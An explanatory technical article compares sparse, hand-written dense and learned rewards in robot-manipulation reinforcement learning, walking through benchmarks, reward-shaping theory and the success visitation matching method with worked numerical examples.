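# Learned dense rewards and hand-specified sparse rewards in robot manipulation

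## What are sparse, dense and learned rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, changing its behaviour to increase a number it receives, called the reward. In robot manipulation, where a robot grasps and moves objects, the simplest choice is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the robot has completed the task and 0 at all other times. A dense reward gives information at most or all steps, for instance by rising as the gripper gets closer to an object. Engineers can write a dense reward by hand as a formula, or they can train a model on past attempts, demonstrations, video or preferences and use its output as a learned reward.

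Robots trained on a learned dense reward often complete the task more reliably, or after less practice, than robots trained on the sparse reward alone, even though researchers judge both by task completion, which is what the sparse reward measures. This does not always happen, and training on a learned reward can also produce unwanted behavior.

### The bowl and the plate

Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a bowl and place it on a plate, a standard task. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of simulated tasks, includes a suite of ten versions that differ in where the correct bowl stands.

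The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the angles of the arm's joints, how far open the gripper is, and where the bowl and the plate are. A simulator stores the state exactly, but a real robot usually has only camera images and readings from its own joints.

An action is one short motor command. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an action for one arm is seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close its fingers. The robot receives 20 actions a second, so a ten-second attempt at the bowl task takes 200 actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting arrangement of the objects to success or a time limit. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the current state or camera image to the next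 action.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ, a number at or below 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. If the reward is sparse and undiscounted, and the episode ends at the first success, the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the expected return is the probability that the policy succeeds. Discounting makes earlier successes count for more. With γ = 0.99, placing a bowl on the plate after 100 steps gives a return of about 0.37, and placing it after 200 steps gives about 0.13.

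### Three rewards for the same task

The sparse reward for the bowl is

r = 1 if the bowl is on the plate, otherwise 0.

A sparse reward needs only a success check. In LIBERO, this is a logical statement such as On(bowl, plate), which the simulator evaluates at each step. The episode ends once every such statement in the task's goal is true. The check can be a single line of code. On a physical robot, somebody has to supply it. In the real-robot experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026), a person watched the arm and gave the reward when it had finished.

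A hand-written dense reward could use distances. Write h for the position of the gripper (the robot's hand), b for the bowl and p for the plate:

r = −(distance from h to b + distance from b to p).

If the gripper starts 30 cm from the bowl and the bowl 40 cm from the plate, the reward is −0.70. It rises to −0.40 when the gripper reaches the bowl, to −0.20 when the arm has carried the bowl halfway, and to about 0 at the end. Even small movements change the reward, so the robot gets feedback long before it first succeeds. But the formula is crude, because it has no term for closing the fingers and pushing the bowl along the table raises the reward as much as carrying it.

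A dense reward can combine several parts. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of tabletop tasks, combined rewards for reaching, grasping and placing, using the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal and a target height for lifting. This is privileged information, which a simulator can provide but a real robot often lacks because it may have no direct access to the positions of objects. Dense rewards also take skill to write, and their quality varies. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmark's two generations of hand-written rewards. For picking and placing an object, the older reward started slightly below zero and reached about 1,200 at success, while the newer one ran from 0 to 10. On a set of ten tasks, one learning algorithm, PaCo, succeeded 26.2% of the time with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones.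 McLean and colleagues think the likely reason is that the newer rewards have similar scales across tasks, which makes the tasks easier to learn together.

A learned reward replaces the formula with a model. Tsao and colleagues train a discriminator, a classifier that looks at a state and an action and estimates whether they came from a successful or a failed episode. If D is its estimate, between 0 and 1, that they came from a success, the reward is

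r = sparse reward + λ · clip(log(D / (1 − D))).

The weight λ sets how much the learned part counts, and the clip cuts off extreme values. Before weighting, the learned part is about +1.39 for a step with D = 0.8, zero for D = 0.5 and about −1.39 for D = 0.2. On a LIBERO task with a black bowl and a plate, the resulting reward was high for approaching the bowl and low for moving towards irrelevant objects such as a drawer, although nobody had written a rule for either.

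Other learned rewards start from different data. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, two camera images and a one-line description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to it. They then train a smaller model to give each image a score r, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

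exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being the preferred image. No one has to measure where the bowl is.

A learned reward needs data, a trained model, and computing power to run it. The discriminator also needs the success check, which sorts its training episodes into successes and failures. Unlike the sparse reward, the model can be wrong about what counts as progress.

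### The simulated benchmarks

Most comparisons between rewards take place in simulation, where a computer can put the bowl back thousands of times and check success without a person in the room. Six benchmarks come up repeatedly:

- Meta-World has a Sawyer robot arm and 50 tabletop tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. Success usually means that the object is within a small distance of its goal, for example 5 cm.
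- LIBERO has a Franka Panda arm and 130 tasks with written instructions, and checks success with logical statements like the one about the bowl. Liu and colleagues supply 50 human demonstrations per task.
- RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens, usually with a Panda arm on a wheeled base. Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024), in *RoboCasa*, defined 100 tasks, 25 of which need a single skill such as turning a knob and 75 a sequence of skills. Recent work often uses 24 of them; in *Hi3R-VLA* (2026) an episode lasts at most 300 to 1,000 steps, depending on the task, and succeeds once the task's success condition holds.
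- Robomimic has one or two Panda arms and five simulated tasks, which range from lifting a cube to assembling a small frame and hanging a wrench on it. The reward is 1 for completion, and Mandlekar and colleagues report the success rate over 50 attempts.
- Franka Kitchen has a Franka arm that operates kitchen fixtures such as a microwave door, a light switch and a sliding cabinet. A task counts as complete when the fixture is close enough to its target position.
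- ManiSkill is a simulator with more than 20 robots and 12 categories of task. In its PickCube task a Franka arm must grasp a cube and hold it still at a random goal position. Success is a coded condition; for a cabinet drawer, it can be that the drawer's joint has moved past a threshold.

The scores are averages over a limited number of attempts. For example, *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) gives results on RoboCasa and LIBERO from 50 attempts per task, so one extra success raises a task's score by two percentage points.

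### Where training starts

How sparse a sparse reward is in practice depends on the policy that the robot starts with.

A robot trained from scratch starts with a random network, so it moves randomly. As Müller and Kudenko point out, all failed episodes then have the same return, so the robot can't learn which movements are better until it reaches the goal by chance. If random movement put the bowl on the plate once in 10,000 episodes, the first reward would take 10,000 episodes on average. Some tasks are easy enough for this not to matter much, at least with a fast simulator. In *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, the paper on the third version of ManiSkill, Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report close to 100% success on PickCube after about one minute of training when the policy was given the cube's position, and a solution after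 about ten minutes when it had to use camera images. Other tasks are far harder. Mandlekar and colleagues could get data from a reinforcement-learning algorithm for only the two easiest Robomimic tasks, because the algorithm failed on the rest even after extensive tuning.

A robot can learn from demonstrations, which people record by steering the arm through the task by remote control. In behavioural cloning, the policy learns to reproduce the recorded action in each situation, without using a reward. Liu and colleagues chose this method for LIBERO because reinforcement learning from a sparse reward is so difficult. Demonstrations can also be used in reinforcement learning. On two Robomimic tasks, Tsao and colleagues added 200 successful demonstrations to the store of past experience from which the algorithm learns, so that it had rewarded episodes from the start.

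Fine-tuning starts from a policy that already has some ability. The largest such policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), pretrained networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. They still fail often. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor to RoboCasa, trained the VLA GR00T N1.5 on 30,000 human demonstrations across 300 kitchen tasks. The model then succeeded in 43.0% of attempts at single-skill tasks, 9.6% at multi-skill tasks from its training data, and 4.4% at new multi-skill tasks.

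Reinforcement learning can raise a pretrained policy's success rate without retraining the whole network. In residual reinforcement learning, a second network learns a correction to add to each of the policy's actions. Another method, DSRL, works with policies that produce an action by gradually refining random noise. It trains a small network to choose the starting noise. Tsao and colleagues applied DSRL to π₀, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, on four LIBERO tasks where π₀ initially succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. At a 20% success rate, one episode in five earns the sparse reward from the start of training. Sparse rewards are therefore a much milder problem here than in training from scratch, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

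### Four meanings of "outperform"

When researchers write that one reward outperforms another, they may mean that it produces a policy with a higher final success rate. If the task is to put a bowl on a plate, for example, the robot succeeds in a larger share of test episodes after the same amount of training.

They may instead mean better sample efficiency, which is how few environment steps or episodes the robot needs to reach a given success rate. With the learned reward of Tsao and colleagues, π₀ needed roughly half as many steps to reach 90% success as it did with the sparse reward. Both policies may still end up equally good, and using fewer steps doesn't necessarily save time or money. Tao and colleagues use separate settings for the shortest training time and for the fewest steps, and Müller and Kudenko say their method uses extra VLM computation to reduce the number of steps on the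 robot.

A third possibility is that more training runs learn anything at all. On a physical arm, Tsao and colleagues found that the sparse reward alone produced no improvement on two of three tasks (picking up a toy corn cob and opening a drawer), while the learned reward raised the policy's success rate above 80%. Averages can hide this effect, because a mean success rate of 50% over ten runs could come from ten policies that each succeed about half the time, or from five perfect ones and five that never learned.

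Finally, a reward can be better because it takes less human effort. Müller and Kudenko's method needs only a short description of the goal from a person, while a hand-written reward needs an engineer who understands the task. Tao and colleagues had to adjust their reward by hand to get safe and robust grasps, even for a robot that picks up cubes. A learned reward that only matches a hand-written one on success may therefore still be the better choice, unless it needed hundreds of demonstrations to train.

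The measure for all of these comparisons is ground-truth success, which means task completion as checked by the benchmark or a human, independent of the reward used in training. Saving human effort means little unless the robot still completes the task. Returns are unsuitable as the measure because each reward has its own scale and a higher return need not mean more completed tasks. Under the distance formula above, a gripper that hovers at the bowl for a whole episode collects −0.40 per step and an arm that never moves collects −0.70, but neither puts the bowl on a plate. Yu and colleagues gave Meta-World a separate success measure for this reason.

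A policy can do well on its training objective and still rarely succeed at the task, even when it is trained by imitation rather than with rewards. Mandlekar and colleagues trained policies by imitation to place a square nut on a rod, and saved copies during training. The best copy succeeded 80.7% of the time, but the copy that best predicted the human operators' actions on held-out demonstrations succeeded 2.7% of the time.

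## How can another reward beat the one that defines success?

With an undiscounted sparse reward, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest success rate, so training on a different reward cannot produce a policy that succeeds more often. Yet π₀ improved faster when Tsao and colleagues trained it on a learned reward.

Another reward can beat the sparse one that defines success because training rarely finds the best policy. A robot has a limited number of episodes, a network of limited size, and an algorithm that makes small changes to the policy based on noisy data. The sparse reward ranks finished policies correctly, but during training the algorithm has to find small changes that improve a bad policy. Another reward can make those changes easier to find, even if it ranks finished policies less accurately.

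Discounting creates a small exception. With γ = 0.99, a fast policy that succeeds 80% of the time after 50 steps has an expected return of about 0.48, while a slow one that always succeeds after 100 steps has about 0.37. Perfect training on the discounted sparse reward would produce the fast policy, so training on a different reward could give a higher success rate even with unlimited data.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tests how the best reward depends on the learner's limits. A simulated bird moved around a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and the designers wanted it to eat as many worms as possible. The bird learned a model of the grid and used it to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers compared a reward for eating alone with the best combination they could find of that reward and a bonus for actions the bird had not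 taken recently. When the bird planned eight or more steps ahead, it could find a route to the worm from anywhere, and the reward for eating was already optimal. When it did no planning, it moved randomly under either reward. At planning depths between these, the bonus helped a lot, sometimes at least as much as two more steps of planning. The researchers conjecture, but don't prove, that a learner without limits would never gain from a reward other than the one that defines success.

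### Finding the first success

Divide the bowl task into four stages: reaching the bowl, grasping it, carrying it and placing it on the plate. Suppose that random movement passes each stage 5% of the time, once the robot has passed the earlier ones. The chance of passing all four is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625,

or one episode in 160,000. At ten seconds per episode, that is more than 18 days of continuous practice for one success on average, and there is a 37% chance of having none by then.

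Now suppose the robot gets a reward for each stage. It first reaches the bowl after about 20 episodes. If it then learns to reach the bowl every time, the first grasp takes about 20 more episodes, and so on. Passing all four stages this way takes about 80 episodes, or less than 15 minutes. With n stages and a chance p of passing each one, the first success takes about 1/pⁿ episodes with the sparse reward and about n/p with a reward for each stage.

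This example is idealised. Its 80 episodes cover only the first passes and leave out the practice needed to master each stage. Adding 1,000 episodes of practice per stage would bring the total to 4,080, still 39 times fewer than 160,000. If the robot moved on once it could pass a stage 90% of the time, rather than every time, the first passes would take about 94 episodes instead of 80. It matters more that the reward detects each stage correctly, that the robot keeps exploring after it starts to collect the earlier rewards, and that the way it passes one stage doesn't make the next one harder.

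In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) ran into several of these problems when they trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Their staged rewards were hand-written rather than learned, but the mechanism is the same. With only a reward for stacking, the arm learned nothing useful. With an added reward of 0.25 for lifting the brick, it learned to grasp, but slowly. A further reward of 0.125 for reaching the brick made this faster, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only with additional rewards that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as the first brick approached the second.

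In one case during the design of these rewards, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The sparse reward worked when Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along successful attempts by an already trained policy. In every training run, the new policy then learned to stack within a million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. This suggests the main problem with the sparse reward had been reaching the goal at all.

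A pretrained policy that passes each of the four stages 70% of the time already completes the task in 24% of episodes. π₀ started at a similar level, so the learned reward must have helped it mainly in some other way.

### Working out which actions helped

Tsao and colleagues attribute slow learning from sparse rewards to credit assignment. A successful attempt at the bowl task might contain 200 actions and end with a single reward of 1. A simple learning algorithm makes all 200 actions more likely, including a detour towards the drawer. It learns to avoid the detour only because, over many episodes, attempts with the detour succeed slightly less often.

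The robot needs many episodes because the outcomes are noisy. Suppose one grasp angle leads to success 20% of the time and another 22%. Each episode's reward is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.4. For the two-point difference to be twice its standard error, the robot needs about 3,200 episodes with each angle. Now suppose a learned reward scores the grasp immediately, with the same average difference but a standard deviation of 0.1. About 200 episodes with each angle are then enough, because the number needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

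The learned reward reduces the data the robot needs by leaving out later events unrelated to the grasp angle, such as the bowl slipping as it reaches the plate. This helps only if the reward's scores are right on average. If they favour the worse angle, the robot will learn the wrong grasp with equally little data.

### Looking only one step ahead

A reward can also reduce how far ahead the robot has to look. One way to build such a reward is with a potential function Φ, which gives each state a score. The robot receives the discounted change in the score as an extra reward:

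γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the expected return from a state if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. With an undiscounted sparse reward, V\* is the highest achievable probability of success from that state. By definition, it satisfies

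V\*(s) = the maximum over actions of E[r + γV\*(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ the next one and E the average over what might happen. If Φ = V\*, the total reward for a step is

r + γV\*(s′) − V\*(s).

V\*(s) is the highest average that the first two terms can reach under any action, so the average total reward is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The robot can therefore act optimally by choosing the action with the highest average reward on the next step.

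For example, suppose the gripper is above the bowl and the best possible chance of success is 0.8. Lowering the gripper correctly keeps the chance at 0.8, so the reward is 0. Knocking the bowl into a corner cuts the chance to 0.5, so the reward is −0.3. The robot learns about the mistake at once rather than at the end of the episode.

Anyone who knew V\* would already have solved the task. A learned reward can only approximate it, and small errors matter when the robot looks just one step ahead. If the approximation is off by up to 0.01 in either direction, each choice can lower the probability of success by up to 0.02. Over 200 steps, the bound on the total loss is 4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 1. A progress score that rises from 0 to 1 over 200 steps gains only 0.005 per step on average, which is less than the error. In practice, a robot trained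 on an imperfect learned reward still has to consider more than the next step.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg turned the choice of reward into a formal problem, the optimal reward problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first stated it in terms of evolution, where the designer's score is an animal's fitness. The best reward r\* is

r\* = the reward r in R that maximises E[F(h)].

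The designer chooses a reward r from a set R. The history h is everything that happens while a particular learner trains on r, and F is the designer's score for that history. For a robot, F could be the number of completed tasks.

The best reward depends on the learner, because the learner's algorithm, memory and training time all affect h. It can't do worse than rewarding the learner directly for what F measures, because R includes that option. This is true by definition, so we can't infer from it how large the gain will be.

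To measure the gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a creature that lived for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose only when it ate, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for being thirsty, although drinking added nothing to fitness directly. The best penalty was about 0.04, and rewards that made relief from thirst too attractive kept the creature from eating often enough. A reward for an intermediate step can therefore help only if its size falls within a narrow range.

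In a second paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested a similar bird that could see the worm only when both were in the same square. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded for eating ate 1.1 worms on average, while one that moved randomly ate 60.5. The rewarded bird did badly because it couldn't remember where it had already looked, and its model led it back to places where it had once found food. With an extra reward for actions it hadn't taken recently, the bird ate 408.7 worms, and it needed this extra reward for its whole life. Singh and colleagues argue that shaping which leaves the optimal policy unchanged is of limited use when the learner can't reach that policy.

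Sorg and colleagues ran the closest of these experiments to a robot arm. They used Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. The standard reward is −1 for every step. A dense reward, roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, led to faster learning at every setting except the one where the algorithm represented the arm's position most coarsely.

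These results don't account for the search needed to find the reward. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 rewards in one experiment, which would be impossible on a physical robot. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such findings "weak mitigation" of a learner's limits, since they show only that better rewards exist. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis looked for ways to improve the reward using experience from the learner's own lifetime.

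### How much data can shaping save?

Later work proved bounds on the amount of data a learner needs. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, studied a learner with an approximate value function Ṽ, such as a rough estimate of the chance of success from each state. They assume that for some number β of at least 1,

V\*(s) ≤ β · Ṽ(s) in every state.

The value estimate Ṽ may be inaccurate, but it must not assign a very low value to a promising state. The analysis also assumes finitely many states, with different states at each step of the episode, and rewards between 0 and 1.

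The UCBVI-Shaped algorithm uses β · Ṽ as a ceiling on how good a state could be. Suppose β = 1.5 and the best available action has a 0.8 chance of success. An action that leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.3 has a ceiling of 0.45, so the algorithm soon stops trying it. It also stops visiting states reachable only through such actions. If Ṽ were 0.6, the ceiling would be 0.9 and the algorithm would have to keep exploring.

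Gupta and colleagues bound the regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over K episodes of training. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is

L · β · Ṽₘₐₓ · √(S′ · A · K),

where L is the number of steps per episode, Ṽₘₐₓ the highest value of Ṽ, A the number of actions and S′ the number of states that Ṽ can't rule out. Without shaping, S′ would be the number of all states, and a second factor of L would replace β · Ṽₘₐₓ. If Ṽ rules out half the states, the main term allows the learner to reach the same average regret in half as many episodes.

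In simulated mazes, the benefit of shaping depended on the layout. Shaping helped a lot when the learner started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because it kept the learner out of the other half. It helped much less when the only corridor led to the goal. Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference, but large ones slowed learning. Gupta and colleagues made these errors by multiplying the true values by random factors, whereas a robot's learned reward may be consistently wrong about one kind of state. Their algorithm uses Ṽ to set ceilings and guide exploration. Robot researchers usually just add the learned reward to the sparse one, so the theorem does not directly cover most robot training.

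Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, took a different approach, based on what a learner can find out from random behaviour. Their simple algorithm tries every sequence of k actions, continues each one randomly to the end of the episode m times, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average return. It then does the same for the next step. The effective horizon H combines the planning depth and the number of random trials:

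H = k + log_A(m),

using the values of k and m that need the least data while still giving the learner at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. The algorithm then needs L² · Aᴴ steps of experience.

An episode might have ten steps, with three possible actions at each. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, H is about 10 and the algorithm needs roughly 5.9 million steps. If each correct action earns a reward of 1, H is about 3.1 and the algorithm needs roughly 3,000 steps. Both step counts leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

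Delaying all the rewards for correct actions until the end of the episode does not change the effective horizon. A random attempt with six correct actions still scores higher than one with three, so the learner can tell which first action was better. The main problem with the sparse reward in this model is therefore that it gives nothing for partial success, and the delay matters much less.

Experiments partly support the theory. Laidlaw and colleagues analysed 155 environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds. In 104 of them, a learner could act optimally by always choosing the action that gives the best average result when followed by random play. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of these but in only 15 of the other 51. Across 77 versions of the grid worlds with added shaping rewards, the predicted change in the amount of data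 needed had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual change for PPO. For another algorithm, DQN, the correlation was only 0.35, compared with 0.70 for an older measure. The theory also assumes that actions come from a short list and always have the same effect, while a robot arm moves continuously and its contacts with objects are hard to predict.

### An early example from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a learned reward slightly outperformed the true reward it was meant to imitate. They trained a reward model on comparisons between pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and trained a policy on the model's output at the same time. Most of their eight simulated robotics tasks were locomotion tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, and none involved manipulating objects.

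With 700 comparisons between clips, training on the learned reward nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, but was less stable. With 1,400, it did slightly better overall, as measured by the true reward. A program, rather than people, made the 1,400 comparisons by choosing whichever clip had earned more true reward, so the learned reward contained no information about the goal that the true reward lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was perhaps "slightly better shaped", because it gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually came before high reward. They did not test this explanation on its own. They also rescaled the learned reward to keep its spread constant, which may have helped.

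On the four-legged robot, comparisons by people worked better than comparisons by the program. Christiano and colleagues asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and think this made the reward more useful. The true reward also had a simple bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The human result comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of five.

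The true rewards in these robotics tasks were already dense because they depended on distances, positions and speeds, so the results do not show that a learned reward beats a sparse one. The result for Enduro, an Atari racing game in the same paper, comes closer to showing this. Random driving rarely overtakes another car, so the learning algorithm made little progress when it trained on the game's own score. People tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking, and a reward learned from their choices produced a better player.

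## Can a robot's own successes and failures be turned into a better reward?

Most learned rewards draw on outside information, such as demonstrations, video or a pretrained model, so if one beats the sparse reward, the extra information may be the whole reason. Success visitation matching, a method from Tsao and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison because its discriminator can learn from only the robot's own episodes and the success check that supplies the sparse reward.

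Any gain must then come from using the same information better. An algorithm that trains on the sparse reward usually estimates each state's value from that of the next, so the effect of a success spreads backwards gradually. The discriminator immediately treats every step of a successful episode as an example of success.

### Turning outcomes into step-by-step rewards

The method works as follows:

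1. Run the starting policy for a few episodes (20 in the LIBERO experiments) and sort them into successes and failures.
2. Train the discriminator to tell steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones.
3. Run the current policy for another episode and add it to the successes or the failures.
4. Update the discriminator, then train the policy on the sparse reward plus the discriminator's clipped log-odds.
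5. Repeat from step 3.

In its exact form, the reward for action a in state s at step h is

r = sparse reward + λ · clip(log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))),

where w⁺ is the share of successful episodes in which the robot took that action in that state at step h, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. Suppose the robot grips the bowl by its rim at step 40 in 30% of successes and 10% of failures. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm 1.10. With λ = 0.05, the value for LIBERO, the grip earns an extra 0.055.

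Although the learned reward is small at each step, it can add up to more than the reward of 1 for finishing. With an average log-odds of 1, it totals 5 over 100 steps before discounting. The clip does little to prevent this because it only cuts off log-odds beyond 20, which a discriminator reaches only when its predicted probability exceeds 99.99999%.

A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't count visits. A classifier can estimate the ratio without counting. Suppose training draws equal numbers of steps from successes and failures, and a state-action pair makes up a share P of the first group and Q of the second. The pair then contributes

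−P log D − Q log(1 − D)

to the usual classification loss. The loss is lowest where P/D = Q/(1 − D), which gives

D = P / (P + Q) and D / (1 − D) = P/Q.

For the rim grip, D is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the odds are 3, as before. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so the estimate also extends to states the robot hasn't visited, though it may be wrong there.

If 20% of episodes succeed and training draws steps in that proportion, rather than equally from successes and failures, D becomes the probability that an episode containing this step succeeds. For the rim grip this is 0.06/0.14, or 0.43, and the log-odds are −0.29, so the reward would penalise the grip even though it is three times as common in successes as in failures. Tsao and colleagues found that equal draws raised average performance only slightly, but were essential for effective learning on three of the seven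 tasks in one LIBERO kitchen.

The name of the method comes from what the reward asks for when there is no clip. The policy's expected total reward is then

probability of success + λ · Σ [KL(policy, failures) − KL(policy, successes)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, here the distributions of visited states and actions. The policy earns more by matching the visits of successful episodes and avoiding those of failed ones.

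### Does the best policy stay the same?

Since the learned part can add up to more than 1, a robot might in principle get more reward by collecting it without ever finishing the task. Tsao and colleagues prove that this is not the best strategy in a simplified setting (Theorem 4.1). They assume exact visit counts for each step and deterministic transitions, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state, although the starting arrangement may vary. Under these assumptions, for any set of past episodes and any positive λ and clip limit, every policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the probability of success.

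Suppose the arm knocks the bowl to the floor and can no longer succeed before the time limit. No successful episode contains that state at that step, so the learned part of the reward takes its lowest possible value there and at every later step. If the arm keeps its chance of success, it can get at least as much reward per step, plus 1 for finishing, so giving up that chance never increases its total reward.

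This argument needs deterministic transitions because it assumes that a robot that has succeeded once can succeed in the same way again. On a real arm, the success may have been luck. Suppose a safe grasp works 90% of the time and a risky one 10%. The robot has tried the safe grasp 100 times, with 90 successes, and the risky one once, successfully. No failure contains the risky grasp, so its log-odds hit the limit of 20 and it gets a bonus of 1. The safe grasp gets a bonus of about zero. Leaving aside the rest of the episode, the risky grasp has an expected reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, against 0.9 for the safe one. More attempts would soon add failures with the risky grasp to the data and correct the mistake, but the guarantee no longer holds for every set of past episodes.

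The theorem also does not address speed, since it treats every success within the time limit as equally good. With exact counts, actions that appear in no past episode get the lowest learned reward. A new route that takes 100 steps can therefore earn less than a familiar one that takes 200.

A discriminator-based reward can also favor slower successes. Suppose D is 0.6 at every step of both a fast and a slow success, and the episode ends when the task is complete. With λ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the return is about 1.65 for a success after 100 steps and 1.89 for one after 200. The slower policy receives less discounted sparse reward but collects the learned reward for longer.

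*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the same incentive in imitation learning with the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative. In its example, an agent can reach a goal in two moves, or in four if it steps back once. The direct route returns about 0.77 and the detour 1.06, even though the step back earns nothing.

Log-odds can be negative, which weakens the incentive if dawdling is more common in failures than in successes. Negative rewards cause the opposite bias, towards ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator easily recognises an untrained policy, so log-odds are mostly negative early in training and agents often learn to end the episode quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) traces both biases to the implicit reward of zero for the state after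 an episode ends. If an arm's episode can end early only through success, a bias towards ending it does little harm. A bias towards prolonging it could make the arm slow, but Tsao and colleagues report success rates rather than completion times, so their results don't show whether this happened.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The largest experiment used 16 LIBERO tasks in three simulated kitchens. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts depending on the task, averaging 21%. Tsao and colleagues improved it with both DSRL and residual reinforcement learning, in three training runs each. The learned reward consistently brought the final success rate above 80%. With DSRL, it gave a clearly higher success rate after 200,000 steps than the sparse reward alone. With residual learning, training with the learned reward either took at most half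 as many steps as with the sparse reward alone or reached a much higher final success rate.

Rare successes still limit how early the method can help, because the discriminator has no positive examples until the robot first succeeds. On the task with a 1% starting success rate, the first 20 episodes had only an 18% chance of containing a success.

On three RoboCasa tasks, the robot had to pick up an object from a counter and put it in a cabinet. Success visitation matching quickly reached about 90% success, while the sparse reward and the other learned rewards did not improve the starting policy. This is the largest difference in the simulated experiments, but the three tasks are variants of a single skill.

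The π₀ experiment covered four more varied LIBERO tasks: turning on a stove, closing a drawer, putting a moka pot on a stove and placing a book in a caddy. The learned reward roughly halved the steps needed to reach 90% on these tasks, but the robot didn't learn any task that it couldn't also learn with the sparse reward.

On the physical arm, the policy had already been trained on more than 60,000 recorded trajectories. With the sparse reward, it improved on only one of the three tasks, covering a knife with a cloth, and did so more slowly than with the learned reward. Tsao and colleagues estimated each success rate from 20 attempts, which gives a standard error of about nine percentage points at 80%. Twenty attempts are too few to distinguish 80% from 90%, but enough to distinguish a policy above 80% from one that never improved.

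They also tested three alternatives to using the discriminator as a reward. On seven LIBERO tasks, they trained the policy to maximise D directly, used D to choose the best of 64 candidate actions, or dropped the discriminator and had the policy imitate its own successful actions. All three did much worse than reinforcement learning on the log-odds reward. One plausible reason is that D scores only the current step, while reinforcement learning also accounts for later rewards. The exact reward formula mattered less. Other increasing functions of D generally did somewhat worse than the log-odds, but all beat the sparse reward alone.

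### What do the robot's own outcomes add to imitation?

Ho and Ermon (2016) had earlier trained a policy on a discriminator's output in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). Their discriminator learned to tell an expert's demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, and the robot earned reward for steps that looked like the expert's. GAIL does not check whether the robot succeeds. It aims to match how often the expert takes each action in each state. If the robot matched these frequencies exactly, it would have learned the expert's policy, because no two policies have the same frequencies.

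On the two Robomimic tasks with 200 demonstrations, Tsao and colleagues found that GAIL and success visitation matching performed almost identically, and both did far better than the sparse reward. They suggest that the two discriminators were trained on nearly the same data. The robot started with a success rate of 0%, so the positive examples were demonstrations and the negative examples were failures. Knowing which of the robot's episodes had succeeded did not measurably improve the learned reward. This comparison is also less clean than the LIBERO one because the positive examples came from people, although the sparse-reward run had the same demonstrations in its stored experience.

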